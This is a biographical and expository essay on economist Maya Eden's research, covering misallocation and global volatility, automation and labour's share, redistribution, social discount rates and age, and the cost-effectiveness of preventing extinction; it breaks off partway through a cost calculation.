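# Maya Eden: an economist's career from the World Bank to Brandeis, Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and Zurich

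## Training and World Bank research, to 2017

Maya Eden studies macroeconomics and the ethics of economic policy, and has been Professor of Economics at the University of Zurich since July 2024. Going by the dates in *Prof. Maya Eden*, a profile from the university's UBS Center, she received her doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2011 and then spent six years at the World Bank. She joined Brandeis University as an assistant professor in 2017 and became an associate professor there in 2022. On her website, Eden describes herself as on leave from Brandeis. Brandeis's *Scholarship and Biography* also lists her as a senior research affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford group that uses economics and philosophy to study how limited resources can do the most good.

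Four terms recur in her work. Macroeconomics is the study of whole economies. A macroeconomist might ask, for example, what a cut in interest rates does to unemployment. Normative economics, or welfare economics, is the study of which outcomes or policies are better. Economists can predict that a tax will shrink output by 1%, but whether the help it pays for is worth that loss is a normative question. A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's consumption or well-being into one ranking of outcomes. If the rule is to add up the logarithms of incomes, then 100 each for Ann and Bob ranks above 180 for Ann and 40 for Bob, even though the second pair has a higher total. According to the Pareto principle, an outcome is better if everyone is better off, so a change that takes Ann from 100 to 110 and Bob from 50 to 51 is an improvement. The principle can't be used to judge most real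 policies, because they leave somebody worse off.

### Jerusalem and MIT

Eden studied mathematics and economics at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and received her BSc in 2006. That September, the university's Center for the Study of Rationality issued her first discussion paper. *Optimal Ties in Contests* (Eden 2006) studies a two-person contest in which the organiser declares a tie whenever the contestants' performances fall within a chosen distance of each other. Eden showed that the contestants' effort does not depend on the prize for a tie. When the two are evenly matched, a little more effort is as likely to turn a loss into a tie as to turn a tie into a win. A larger tie prize makes the first change worth more and the second worth less, and the two effects cancel. She also found cases in which the organiser does best by allowing ties.

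Her MIT thesis, *Financial Distortions and the Distribution of Global Volatility* (2011), consists of three essays on finance and economic instability. Her main adviser was Ricardo Caballero, and Arnaud Costinot and Guido Lorenzoni also advised her. The first essay became the paper on volatility described below. In the second, Eden argued that banks and financial markets are an inferior way of getting money to the right producers. In her account, a government could allocate resources efficiently by taxing production, or by subsidising unproductive savings, until input prices adjusted, whereas a financial sector uses too many productive resources and adds liquidity shortages and surges of unemployment. In the third, she studied lending from rich countries to entrepreneurs in emerging economies who cannot borrow freely. The lenders extract rents (income beyond what they need to be willing to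 lend), so opening up to foreign finance moves surplus from the poorer region to the richer one, which Eden called a "regressive transfer".

### At the World Bank and the Treasury

Eden joined the Macroeconomics and Growth Team of the World Bank's research department in August 2011, according to her World Bank staff profile. For some of that time, she was also a part-time visiting researcher at the Office of Financial Research, a US Treasury unit that studies financial stability.

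She co-authored much of her work in these years. RePEc, an index of economics papers, lists two working papers with Aart Kraay: one on sovereign defaults and expropriations (2012, also with Rong Qian) and one on the returns to government investment in low-income countries, including whether it draws in private investment (2014). She wrote with Ha Nguyen on misaligned exchange rates and on inflation in developing economies, and with Nguyen and David Bulman on whether countries get stuck at middle income. *Safe Assets as Commodity Money*, written with Benjamin Kay, came out as an Office of Financial Research working paper in 2015 and in a journal in 2019. She also wrote a 2016 paper with Benjamin Eden on the welfare cost of inflation.

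### Why badly sorted economies swing more

Emerging economies have often swung sharply when foreign money arrived or left, while rich countries, at least before 2008, mostly did not. In *Misallocation and the Distribution of Global Volatility*, Eden (2017) traced this difference to how well an economy chooses which projects to fund. The paper appeared in the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal. She had developed the same idea in a 2012 World Bank working paper, *Financial Distortions and the Distribution of Global Volatility*, based on the first chapter of her thesis.

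The 2012 model has a single input, "funding", which stands in for workers, equipment and materials. Every project needs one unit of it, and some projects produce more than others. An efficient economy funds the best projects first, so each further unit goes to a slightly worse project and brings a smaller return. Economists call this decreasing returns. Eden argued that, for an economy as a whole, decreasing returns result from this ordering of projects, whereas textbooks tend to attribute them to technology.

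If lenders cannot tell good projects from bad, or if borrowers with political connections get funded first, some excellent projects have to wait. In the extreme case, which Eden used as her running example, lenders fund projects in random order, so the next unit of funding always earns the average return.

An example with invented numbers shows how a funding cut can reduce output by a larger share when projects are chosen at random. An economy has money for five of ten projects, which yield 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. If it is efficient, it picks the top five and produces 40. If it picks at random, it can expect to produce 27.5. Funding then falls by a fifth, leaving enough for four projects. The efficient economy drops its worst active project, which yields 6, and loses 15% of its output. The random economy drops an average project, which yields 5.5, and loses 20%.

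Eden did not need the random case for the general result. She needed a condition known as log supermodularity, to which, as she wrote in her thesis acknowledgments, Costinot had introduced her. Let y(F, φ) be the return on the next unit of funding when the economy has F units and a level of distortion φ. For any F larger than F′ and any φ larger than φ′, the condition is

y(F, φ′) / y(F′, φ′) ≤ y(F, φ) / y(F′, φ).

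As funding grows, the return on the next unit falls proportionally less in the more distorted economy, so a 1% change in funding changes output by a larger percentage there. That percentage equals the return on the next unit divided by the average return on the units already in use. Bad projects that already have funding lower the average, while good projects still waiting for it keep the next unit's return higher. A shock that changes every project's productivity by the same proportion changes output by the same percentage in both economies.

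Eden then allowed funds to move across borders. Investors shift them between a well-sorted rich region and a badly sorted emerging one until the next unit earns the same return, r, in both. If the world's supply of funds shrinks, some projects must stop. Most active projects in the rich region earn well above r, so few of them close. Many in the emerging region earn close to r, so a small rise in r closes them. With random ordering, the emerging region absorbs the whole shock and r does not change. Eden described this as a law of "conservation of volatility", in which stability in rich countries and volatility in emerging ones result from the same adjustment, with the rich region in effect exporting its funding shocks.

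Eden proved that integration widens the gap in volatility between the two regions, provided that it shifts little funding, on average, from one to the other. To show that output in the rich region becomes steadier, she also had to assume that swings in the supply of funds are large compared with swings in relative productivity. She needed this assumption because integration exposes each region to the other's good and bad years, which raises volatility in both.

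The 2012 paper goes further and tries to explain the subprime crisis. Sorting good projects from bad costs banks money, and when funding is very cheap, nearly every project is worth funding, so banks stop paying to sort them. Output is then higher and steadier in ordinary times. But in a large contraction, the financial system can no longer identify the worst projects to close, and good ones close too. On this account, cheap money in an integrated world weakened rich countries' banks before the crisis.

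Using International Monetary Fund data, Eden compared the volatility of output growth in the 1980s, in 1990–2003 and in 2004–2011. Between the first two periods, volatility fell in developed economies and rose in emerging ones. In the last, it jumped in both. This fits the model, but the comparison covers only two groups of countries over three periods in which much else changed. Her firm-level data bear more directly on the key assumption, that good projects are funded last. As that assumption implies, productive firms in emerging economies were relatively more sensitive to swings in the overall supply of funds, and less productive firms relatively less so.

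### Automation and labour's share of income

Eden's other main project at the Bank was about the effect of computers on American incomes. She and Paul Gaggl, of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, circulated a first version of the paper in 2015 and published the final one, *On the Welfare Implications of Automation*, in the *Review of Economic Dynamics* in 2018. They asked how much of the gradual decline in workers' share of US national income came from information and communication technology (ICT).

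They began by dividing income more finely than usual. They separated capital income earned by ICT from that earned by all other capital, and pay in "routine" occupations, which are relatively easy to automate, from pay in non-routine ones. In their September 2016 draft, *On the Welfare Implications of Automation*, they reported that ICT's share of income had risen seven-fold since the 1950s, while the share of other types of capital showed no trend. Pay had meanwhile shifted from routine to non-routine occupations, so the share of income going to routine workers had fallen much more steeply than labour's total share, which had fallen only mildly.

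In the second stage, Eden and Gaggl calibrated a model economy, choosing its parameters so that it reproduced these trends. The most important parameters describe how easily firms can swap one input for another. ICT became far cheaper over the period, so its share of income could grow only if firms increased their purchases by more than enough to offset the lower price. The growth of that share therefore helps show how readily ICT replaces other inputs. Eden and Gaggl put the resulting production structure into a standard growth model and ran counterfactual simulations.

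Eden and Gaggl found that automation could account for half of the decline in labour's share, but was unlikely to be the only cause of the fall in routine workers' share. In the 2016 draft, they also attributed 27% of the growth in output per person since 1990 to automation. The first version, *On the welfare implications of automation* (Eden and Gaggl, 2015), had already concluded that ICT did much more to redistribute income among workers than between workers and owners of capital. These estimates date from 2015 to 2018 and concern the information technology of the preceding decades.

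The published paper estimates the overall welfare gain at 4%. This is best read as an upper bound, since it excludes what firms spend on reorganising around new technology. The estimate also comes from a "representative agent" model, in which one household earns all the wages and owns all the machines, so it cannot show a bookkeeper losing a salary while a shareholder gains a higher dividend. Results can change considerably without that assumption. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) modelled displaced workers who cannot borrow enough to support themselves through the transition, and found that a government could raise welfare by slowing automation. The gain was coincidentally also 4%.

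### Roads or cash

Eden left the World Bank in 2017. In March of that year, *Is there enough redistribution?* (Eden 2017) used a social welfare function to assess whether countries would gain by giving more to the poor.

Such a function requires a number for how much more a dollar matters to a poor person than to a rich one. Eden based hers on attitudes to risk. In *Is there enough redistribution?*, a plain-language commentary for Brookings, she explained that people pay a premium for insurance that guarantees them a basic income, and that their willingness to pay is a good indicator of how bad poverty is. The answer depends heavily on the number chosen. In the formula economists most often use, a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 makes an extra dollar worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the consumption, while a coefficient of 2 makes it worth a hundred times as much.

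She first considered a small, uniform rise in taxes on labour income, with the proceeds paid out in equal cash payments to everyone. The tax discourages some work and the payments cost something to administer, but she found that the vast majority of countries would still benefit, even under very conservative assumptions about risk aversion.

The second exercise holds taxes fixed and funds transfers by cutting public investment. For each country, Eden calculated the rate of return on investment at which a government should be indifferent between the two uses. The results vary widely with the parameters. On the most conservative ones, the average country should fund any project with a positive social return before it spends more on transfers. On other plausible parameters, most governments should move money into transfers unless the investment returns more than 20%. Actual returns are also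 hard to determine. Eden cited a suggestion by Edward Gramlich, a former governor of the US Federal Reserve, that returns on American infrastructure projects might range from below zero to 35%. The case for higher taxes and transfers therefore looks much more robust than any general advice on choosing between public investment and transfers.

The step from insurance to redistribution is open to dispute. Data on insurance show how people weigh their own possible futures, but cannot establish that a government should weigh two people in the same way when it taxes one to pay the other. People also differ in how much risk they will bear, a complication Eden took up after leaving the Bank, in *Welfare Analysis with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences* (2020).

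Years later, in Zurich, Eden described the same choice as part of her daily work at the Bank. *Can Fair Decisions Be Calculated?*, Simpson's article for the university's news site, reports that she often calculated the economic impact of development programmes to help the Bank decide which loans to prioritise. She estimated, for example, whether new roads would bring growth and what direct payments to poor households would do. Analysts judge roads by averages such as income per person, but the payments are meant to improve life for the poorest, so ranking the two requires deciding whose gains count for more. Her training had prepared her to estimate these effects but not to make that decision. She told Simpson that economic policy issues "are often ethical questions in disguise", and in her view economists too often leave them to policymakers or ethics committees.

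## Brandeis: inequality and the weight of the future, 2017 to 2023

Eden moved from the World Bank to the economics department at Brandeis in the autumn of 2017. According to Brandeis, she also had posts or ties at its business school and at an institute for economic and racial equity, and held a faculty fellowship in 2020–21. She is affiliated with the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a London charity that promotes research on economic policy, according to RePEc and her own papers. The honours on her Brandeis profile instead include the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, a different body with the same initials.

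### When people disagree about risk

Eden's 2017 work on redistribution used people's dislike of risk as a guide to how bad inequality is. It treated an unequal society as a lottery in which you know the possible incomes but not which one will be yours. The lottery's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed income you would accept in its place. If everyone felt the same about risk, a government could use that figure to decide how much equality is worth. But more cautious people would accept a lower guaranteed income, and it is unclear whose answer should count.

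*Welfare Analysis with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences* (Eden, 2020, *Journal of Political Economy*) deals with disagreement about risk through a repeated procedure. Each person names a certainty equivalent for the original lottery. Those amounts become the prizes in a new lottery, everyone names a certainty equivalent for that one, and the process continues until the amounts converge.

In an invented example, Ann has 100 and Bob has 25. Ann is risk-neutral, so her certainty equivalent is the average, 62.5. Bob is cautious, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, and his is 40. The next lottery therefore has prizes of 62.5 and 40, which Ann values at 51.25 and Bob at 48.8. Another round gives 50.02 and 49.98, and the limit is exactly 50. The gap keeps shrinking because a certainty equivalent always lies between the best and the worst prize.

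Eden interpreted the limit as the "equally distributed equivalent" of the starting incomes, the income that would be just as good as the unequal distribution if everyone had it. Ann and Bob start with 125 between them. Their equivalent is 50 each, or 100 in total, so society should be willing to lose up to 25, a fifth of its income, to make them equal. The most it should lose would be nothing if only Ann's preferences counted and 45 if only Bob's did.

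The answer depends on how incomes are spread, not on who has them, so it is still 50 if Bob has the 100. Adding up each person's own utility lacks this property, and can favour taking money from a poorer person to give to a richer one when their attitudes to risk differ. Eden's method still assumes that attitudes to risk should determine attitudes to inequality. In a society of gamblers, the limit would be close to the average income, and the government would have little reason to help the poor, however badly off they were.

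In the discussion paper *Aggregating Welfare Gains* (Eden 2020), she asked how a government could decide on a policy if it knew only the policy's objective effects and each person's "welfare gain". She required the decision rule to respect the Pareto principle and a weak form of anonymity. She proved that either exactly one rule qualifies or none does, depending on what one assumes about people's preferences.

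### Later birth and younger age

A social discount rate converts future consumption into its present value. Avoiding $100 of climate damage 60 years from now is worth about $3 today at a rate of 6% a year, and about $41 at 1.5%. William Nordhaus, a leading climate economist, proposed 6% in 2007, based on long-run returns to capital. Nicholas Stern, another leading climate economist, proposed 1.5% in 2008, based on fairness between generations.

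Stern's generational discount rate, which applies to the lifetime well-being of people born later, was lower still, at 0.1%. He kept it above zero only to allow for a small chance of extinction. The two rates differ because of economic growth: if people in future are richer, an extra dollar does less for them. The standard formula, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928, is

r^s = ρ^s + ηg,

where r^s is the social discount rate, ρ^s is the generational rate, g is the growth rate of consumption and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

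Economists usually analyse social discount rates in models where each generation dies before the next appears. In *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, published in *Econometrica*, Eden (2023) let the generations overlap. People born later are then younger than others alive at the same time, so a planner cannot decide how much later birth matters without deciding how much age matters. The Covid-19 pandemic had made the question of age pressing, because the disease posed different risks to older and younger people.

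Her simplest example has two generations, A and B. A is young in period −1 and old in period 0, while B is young in period 0 and old in period 1. Everyone starts with the same consumption, and a planner compares small additions to it.

- M compares people of different ages at the same time. In period 0, one extra unit for A, who is old, is as good as M extra units for B, who is young. If M is below 1, the planner favours the young.
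- R compares two stages of the same life. One extra unit for B when young is as good as R extra units for B when old.
- r^s compares old people from different generations. One extra unit for A when old is as good as 1 + r^s extra units for B when old.

Start with one unit for A when old. The planner would exchange it for M units for B when young, and would exchange those for R × M units for B when old. By the definition of r^s, the original unit is also worth 1 + r^s units for B when old. Therefore

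1 + r^s = R × M.

Suppose R is 1.5, so people want 50% more if they have to wait until old age. A planner who ignores age sets M at 1, which makes r^s 50% per period. A planner who ignores birth dates sets r^s at zero, which makes M two thirds, so $1 for an old person counts the same as 67 cents for a young one. A planner can ignore both age and birth dates only if R is 1.

But R describes B's own preferences, and people who discount their own future have an R above 1. If B were offered either 1 unit when young or 1.2 units when old, B would take the 1 unit. A planner with an R of 1 would choose the 1.2 units, although B is the only person affected. That breaks the Pareto principle, and Eden called such a planner paternalistic.

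Perhaps the planner should overrule people's own discounting of the future. In *The Social Discount Rate*, Caplin and Leahy argued that people discount the future too much and that a benevolent planner would generally give later consumption more weight than they do. The blogger Nicholas Decker, in a reply to Eden titled *Should We Take Everything from the Old to Give to the Young?*, suggested that we are not quite the same people over time, so someone who spends recklessly now is in a sense harming somebody else. Eden acknowledged that governments already act on such views, for example by subsidising retirement savings. But she answered that the dispute over the social discount rate is about trade-offs between generations, not about whether people save enough for themselves. She added that many people would object to a government interfering in their saving.

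### A tenth for the old

Eden then worked out how large the conflict could be for a planner who adds up everyone's lifetime utility. In her main example, utility is the logarithm of consumption and people discount their own future enjoyment at 4% a year. A 20-year-old therefore gives enjoyment at 80 a weight of 1/1.04^60, just under a tenth of the weight given to enjoyment now. If the generational rate is zero, the planner counts every life equally and values each life as the person living it does. An 80-year-old's enjoyment today then has about a tenth of the weight of a 20-year-old's. With logarithmic utility, the planner should divide a fixed total of consumption in proportion to these weights, so the 80-year-old should consume about a tenth as much as the 20-year-old.

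Today's old people lose from this arrangement. Everyone born later gains by their own standards, since they consume more in the early years they care about most. A planner with a zero generational rate gives their lives full weight. If the planner discounts later-born lives at 4%, the 80-year-old's earlier birth exactly offsets the lower weight on consumption in old age, and equal consumption is best.

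Eden wanted to see what the objective itself recommends, not to propose a policy, so she assumed that the planner could move consumption between age groups at no cost and had made no promises about pensions. The figure of a tenth also depends on how much people dislike uneven consumption over their lives, measured by a parameter, γ, that equals 1 for logarithmic utility. When γ is 10, the 80-year-old gets 79% of the 20-year-old's consumption, and when it is 0.5, only 1%. The conflict disappears if people don't discount their own future at all, but Eden noted that most direct estimates put their discounting well above zero.

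Eden used a climate model developed by Mikhail Golosov and colleagues to illustrate a drawback of a high generational rate. In the model, an economy can run on oil, coal or expensive green energy, and carbon emissions lower future productivity. A planner with a 4% generational rate divides consumption equally between age groups but depletes natural resources faster than one with a rate of 0.1%. Starting about 800 years from now, every age group consumes more under the lower rate. After 2,000 years, 80-year-olds consume 13 times as much as under the higher rate, and the average person 56 times as much.

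No model can forecast an economy 2,000 years ahead, and in this exercise 80-year-olds would not benefit for another 800 years. Still, it shows that equality between age groups can come at the expense of everyone in the distant future. The planner cannot avoid this trade-off by using a discount rate of 4% for pensions and 0.1% for the climate, because in this framework the measure of welfare has to stay the same whatever the options are.

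### Six dollars or seven

Eden's more general result does not need logarithms or a planner who adds up utilities. If people can save at a market interest rate r^m, then R over 60 years must be at least (1 + r^m)^60, since anyone with a lower R would save more. A planner who respects their preferences has to use that R. Writing M for the comparison between an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old, it follows that

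M ≤ ((1 + r^s) / (1 + r^m))^60.

Eden took Nordhaus's 6% as the market rate and Stern's 1.5% as the social rate. She gave the bound as about 0.06 and concluded that it is better to give $6 to a 20-year-old than $100 to an 80-year-old. Her figure matches an approximation she used for a chart, (1 − 0.045)^60. The exact value, (1.015/1.06)^60, is about 0.074, or $7.40, but the difference does not affect her argument.

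The choice of market rate matters much more. In a 2022 revision of the paper, Eden noted that economists disagree about the right long-run rate, and that her own estimate of around 6% was above the return on risk-free assets. With a market rate of 3%, Stern's 1.5% gives a bound of $41, which still favours the young, but much less.

The formula also shows how much paternalism is needed to avoid the conflict. At 6%, a 20-year-old would want about $3,300 at age 80 in return for giving up $100 today. A planner who wants to combine Stern's rate with equal treatment of all ages has to believe that $244 would be enough. Even someone who thinks people are somewhat short-sighted could find that hard to accept.

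Postponing the problem doesn't help much either. Over 120 years, the bound applies to the geometric mean of M today and M in 60 years, so a planner who treats old and young equally today has to favour the young even more strongly later. By Eden's figures, in 60 years it would be better to give 36 cents to a 20-year-old than $100 to an 80-year-old. The exact bound is about 55 cents.

### Can market rates settle it?

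Decker doubted that market rates reveal how much people care about their future. He argued that some people choose money now because they cannot borrow, and others because they may die or become less able to enjoy it later. The point about borrowing is a fair criticism of estimates like the 4% in Eden's example, but it doesn't weaken her general bound. Someone who cannot borrow values money now more than the market rate implies, which raises R and lowers M further.

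Mortality is a better objection, since everyone in Eden's model lives to the same age. If only half of 20-year-olds reach 80, part of the interest they demand is compensation for the risk of dying before they can collect. Removing that compensation would roughly double the bound, from $7.40 to about $15, which still leaves a large preference for the young.

Others object to using market rates at all. In *Choosing the Future*, a review of the debate, Millner and Heal concluded that the market-based approach is not entirely persuasive even if markets are perfect, and that imperfect markets weaken it further. They also considered the ethical approach open to criticism.

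Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber had argued in 2015 that the market interest rate is largely irrelevant over long horizons. They split a transfer between distant generations into a transfer between two people at their births and transfers within each person's life. Over centuries, the transfer between births matters most, and no market sets a price for it.

Eden divided the same transfer into different steps. A dollar going from a 40-year-old in 2020 to a 40-year-old in 2080 first goes to a 20-year-old in 2020. That person saves it until 2040 and then, at 40, gives it to someone who is 20, and so on. Every step is either saving within one life, where the market rate applies, or a gift between people alive at the same time. She concluded that the market rate matters at any horizon.

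Both ways of dividing the transfer are valid, and neither determines what the social discount rate should be. Someone who is sure that all generations matter equally can start from that assumption and accept whatever M results. Eden's version will appeal more to people who are more confident comparing a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old alive today than comparing people born centuries apart. Despite the disagreement, she named Fleurbaey as an important influence in a later interview with the University of Zurich.

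### How her conclusion changed

Eden had drawn a firmer conclusion in the September 2021 version, *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* (Eden 2021), where she reasoned from the treatment of age groups to the discount rate. She began with a planner who wants to maximise the sum of utilities in each period. Data on 21,570 American households showed no relationship between age and consumption once she controlled for family type. If people of all ages get the same benefit from an extra dollar at the same level of consumption, there is little to gain from moving money between them, so M must be close to 1. The social discount rate must then lie between 0.2 percentage points below the market rate and 0.6 above it. She summarised this in the abstract as "within a percentage point of the market interest rate". If the market rate is 6%, this range excludes Stern's 1.5%.

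The calculation depended on the assumption that age does not affect how much people get out of consumption, and her evidence for it was mixed. In a national health survey, people of different ages were about equally likely to report little interest or pleasure in doing things. Older people spent more of their money on medical care, which suggests that an extra dollar may benefit them more. But sight and hearing decline with age, which could make it benefit them less.

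The published version has neither this calculation nor the figure in the abstract. Eden wrote instead that her two questions, about age groups and future generations, are equivalent, and that "caring more about the future means caring less about the elderly". This claim is weaker and safer, because it doesn't require measuring how much an 80-year-old enjoys a dollar.

It also allows more than one response. A government could accept that the young should come first. Eden said in 2021 that in the United States this would mean substantial cuts to Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve older people, to pay for schools, child care and playgrounds. Decker put those two programmes at 35% of the federal budget. When the paper came out in November 2023, US budget officials were calling for lower discount rates in policy analysis. A writer on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, in a post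 named after Eden's paper, welcomed the idea but doubted that the government would apply it consistently and start spending less on the elderly.

A planner can also accept a social discount rate close to the market rate without caring less about people because they are born later. Eden pointed out in 2021 that a planner who dislikes inequality between lives may discount future consumption because future people will be richer. In Ramsey's formula, growth of 2% and an η of 3 give a social discount rate of 6% even if the generational rate is zero. This justification holds only while growth continues, and uncontrolled climate change could end that growth. In *Intergenerational Discounting and Inequality*, Nesje and Piacquadio later studied every theory of justice that separates these two reasons for discounting, and the limits of that separation.

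Eden's own discussion in 2023 ends with the more radical option of giving up consequentialism, by which she meant the view that society should pursue the same objective whatever options it faces. She concluded that this is necessary for anyone who wants to treat all ages equally when designing redistribution, take the long run seriously when setting climate policy, and defer to individuals on retirement savings, because no single social objective can do all three.

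Letting the objective vary with the context can make a planner's choices cycle, as the two-generation example shows. The example starts with 1 extra unit for B when young. A planner who ignores age would rather give 1.01 units to A, who is old at the time. A planner who ignores birth dates would rather give 1.02 units to B when old. But B would rather have the 1 unit when young, so a planner who defers to B returns to the original allocation, even though each change looked like an improvement. Eden did not propose a rule for choosing when all three options are available at once.

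## The Global Priorities Institute and the value of preventing extinction, 2021 to 2025

Eden presented her discounting paper on 24 June 2021 at the Global Priorities Institute's *7th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, held online. The institute also published it as a working paper that year.

The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 and had chosen longtermism as its first focus by the end of that year. In a review of its work in 2021, the institute described longtermism as roughly the idea that the most cost-effective ways to do good involve influencing the very far future, thousands or even millions of years from now. It had 15 full-time researchers by early 2022. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on global catastrophic risks, later recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 for the institute's running costs.

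The Global Priorities Institute's *Our team* page listed Eden as a senior research affiliate by June 2022. Neither that page nor her Brandeis profile gives a start date or any duties. The other senior affiliates on a later version of the page include academics with posts in Paris, Texas and Warwick, so the title seems to have meant a research connection rather than a job in Oxford. The 2021 workshop plausibly led to the affiliation. The institute wrote that several outside authors had produced working papers as a fairly direct result of contact with it, but it did not name them.

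In an October 2024 interview, which the UBS Center republished as *Maya Eden joins us as affiliated professor* (Le Goff 2025), Eden called the institute's work her biggest source of inspiration. She also credited conversations with the economists Itai Sher of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Paolo Piacquadio of the University of St. Gallen. The other influence she named was Marc Fleurbaey, who sat on the institute's board of advisers.

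When Eden moved to the University of Zurich in July 2024, the university's notice, *Maya Eden, new member of the professorial staff*, still described her as an affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute. The institute closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason on its closing page. Her website no longer mentions the institute.

### Why extinction might be special

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), Gustav Alexandrie, a predoctoral fellow at the institute, and Eden questioned a common argument for making the prevention of human extinction the top priority. Oxford University Press published the working paper in August 2025 as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, with "Existential" changed to "Extinction" in the chapter's title.

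The argument goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared three outcomes:

1. No catastrophe occurs.
2. A catastrophe kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A catastrophe kills everyone.

With 8 billion people alive, the second outcome kills 7.92 billion and the third also kills the remaining 80 million. If only people alive today count, going from the first outcome to the second is 99 times as bad as going from the second to the third. Parfit thought the second step was worse if all generations count equally. Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and only extinction prevents everyone who would have lived in that time from being born.

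Alexandrie and Eden called this the long-run argument. They considered measures that matter mainly because they change how many people live, and split the argument into two premises. The first is that the value of such a measure is roughly proportional to its effect on population over the long run. This follows if every good life adds the same value regardless of when someone lives it, and if most lives in the far future will be good. Both assumptions are controversial in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Alexandrie and Eden granted them for the sake of argument.

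They challenged the second premise, that extra money raises long-run population most if it goes towards preventing extinction. It depends on two assumptions:

- Recovery: after any catastrophe short of extinction, population returns to its earlier path.
- Priority of saving lives: the cheapest way to raise long-run population is to save lives, not, for example, to change norms about family size or to expand the supply of natural resources.

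If saving lives is the best approach, and extinction is the only loss of life with a permanent effect on population, then preventing extinction is the best option.

### A score for each catastrophe

To compare extinction with smaller catastrophes, Alexandrie and Eden needed to know what an extra dollar would achieve against each. They worked this out from existing government spending. If governments care only about people alive now, and each further dollar spent against a given risk achieves less than the last, they should move money towards the risk with the best return until the last dollar spent against each risk saves the same expected number of current lives.

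Let C_i(m_i) be the probability of catastrophe i when governments spend m_i on preventing it. Let U_i be the number of current lives if it happens, as a share of the number if nothing does, so that U_0 = 1. At the governments' best allocation,

C_i′(m_i) × (U_i − U_0) = λ

for every catastrophe, where C_i′ is the change in probability from one more dollar and λ is the same number throughout. A philanthropist who counts all generations equally cares instead about W_i, the corresponding share of all current and future lives. To that person, one more dollar is worth

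C_i′(m_i) × (W_i − W_0) = λ × (W_i − W_0) / (U_i − U_0).

The fraction at the end is the long-term value ratio, which is the share of all current and future lives that a catastrophe would eliminate, divided by the share of current lives it would eliminate. Since λ does not vary, the philanthropist can rank the risks by this ratio alone, without knowing how likely each one is. Extinction eliminates 100% of both, so its ratio is 1.

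An example with invented numbers shows why preventing extinction does not score higher. Suppose the last $1 billion of government spending could lower either the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of people by 1 in 100,000 or the chance of extinction by 1 in a million. Either use saves 8,000 current lives in expectation. If population never recovers from the smaller catastrophe, 10% of all future lives are lost too, so the two uses are also equally good for the future. If population recovers enough that only 1% of all lives are lost, preventing extinction is ten times better for the future.

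With recovery, the ratio is therefore below 1 for every smaller catastrophe. In a forum summary of the chapter, Alexandrie wrote that recovery would raise the ratio above 1. This looks like a slip, because he concludes that extinction prevention comes out ahead only with recovery, which requires a ratio below 1.

### How many children would the survivors have?

If a pandemic killed half the world's workers but left farms and factories intact, each survivor would have twice as much land and machinery to work with, so wages would rise. Average wealth would rise too, since fewer people would share it. Living standards in Europe seem to have risen this way after the Black Death, although historians disagree about how much workers gained. Whether the population recovers depends on how the survivors respond, and Alexandrie and Eden compared three models of that response.

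In the first, social norms determine family size regardless of economic conditions. The survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, and population stays 50% below its earlier path until the norms change. A catastrophe of any size has a ratio of 1, so preventing extinction is just as good as preventing a smaller disaster.

The second model dates back to Thomas Malthus in 1798. Natural resources limit population, and people have more children when they can afford them. After the pandemic, survivors are richer, so they have larger families until population reaches the limit again. Population therefore recovers in this model, but saving lives does not necessarily take priority. If farmland sets the limit, 1% more farmland eventually means 1% more people, permanently. Preventing the permanent loss of farmland then has a ratio of 1, the same as preventing extinction.

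Robert Barro and Gary Becker developed the third model in the late 1980s, and economists commonly use it to study modern fertility. It has no fixed natural resources. Parents care about their own consumption, how many children they have and how well those children live:

u_t = c_t^σ + α × n_t^(1−ε) × u_(t+1).

Here u_t is the well-being of a person in generation t, c_t is that person's consumption and n_t is the number of children. The parameter α measures how much parents value having children, while σ and ε determine how quickly extra consumption and extra children lose value. Higher wages let parents afford more children, but each child also costs them more in lost earnings. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, a child takes up 16% of a parent's working time.

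For catastrophes that kill less than 13% of people, the first effect is stronger and population partly recovers. Above 13%, the second effect is stronger and the loss grows over the generations. The ratio peaks at just under 2.4 for catastrophes that kill about 35% of people, meaning that population would end up roughly 80% lower. The ratio has to fall for larger catastrophes because at most all future lives can be lost. If 80% of people die, for example, it can't exceed 1.25.

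This result comes from one set of parameters in an economy with no technological progress and a constant population before the catastrophe. Alexandrie and Eden concluded only that some smaller risks could have a ratio above 1.

### Half the people and half the machines

Their more general argument does not depend on these parameters. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the capital, such as factories and buildings. Each survivor has as much capital to work with as before. The argument assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that half the workers with half the capital produce half the output. Wages, interest rates and wealth per person then stay the same. If parents respond to their own circumstances and not to the size of the world economy, they have as many children as they would have had without the war. Population stays 50% lower, and the ratio is 1.

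Recovery therefore depends on how much capital is destroyed as well as how many people die. A pandemic and an asteroid could kill the same number of people but affect later generations very differently, because only the asteroid would also destroy cities.

The argument is incomplete where natural resources are scarce. If the war kills half the population but leaves all the farmland usable, each survivor has twice as much land, and a Malthusian population grows back. As Alexandrie noted in his summary, the Malthusian model rules out recovery only if the catastrophe destroys natural resources in the same proportion as people. The argument also leaves out any effect of population on technological progress. A world with half as many people may produce fewer new ideas and so have lower incomes. Eden and Kevin Kuruc examined the relationship between population and income in a 2024 working paper.

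### The $45,000 life

A philanthropist cannot easily buy protection against half a nuclear war, so Alexandrie and Eden also described something that money could buy. It combines saving a life with adding enough capital for one more person. They costed it as follows:

- The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that distributing bed nets against malaria saves a life for about $5,000.
- World output is about $12,000 per person, and a third of it, $4,000, is income from capital.
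- Capital has to earn about 10% a year, made up of 5% interest and 5% to replace what wears out. An income of $4,000 therefore implies $40,000 of capital per person.

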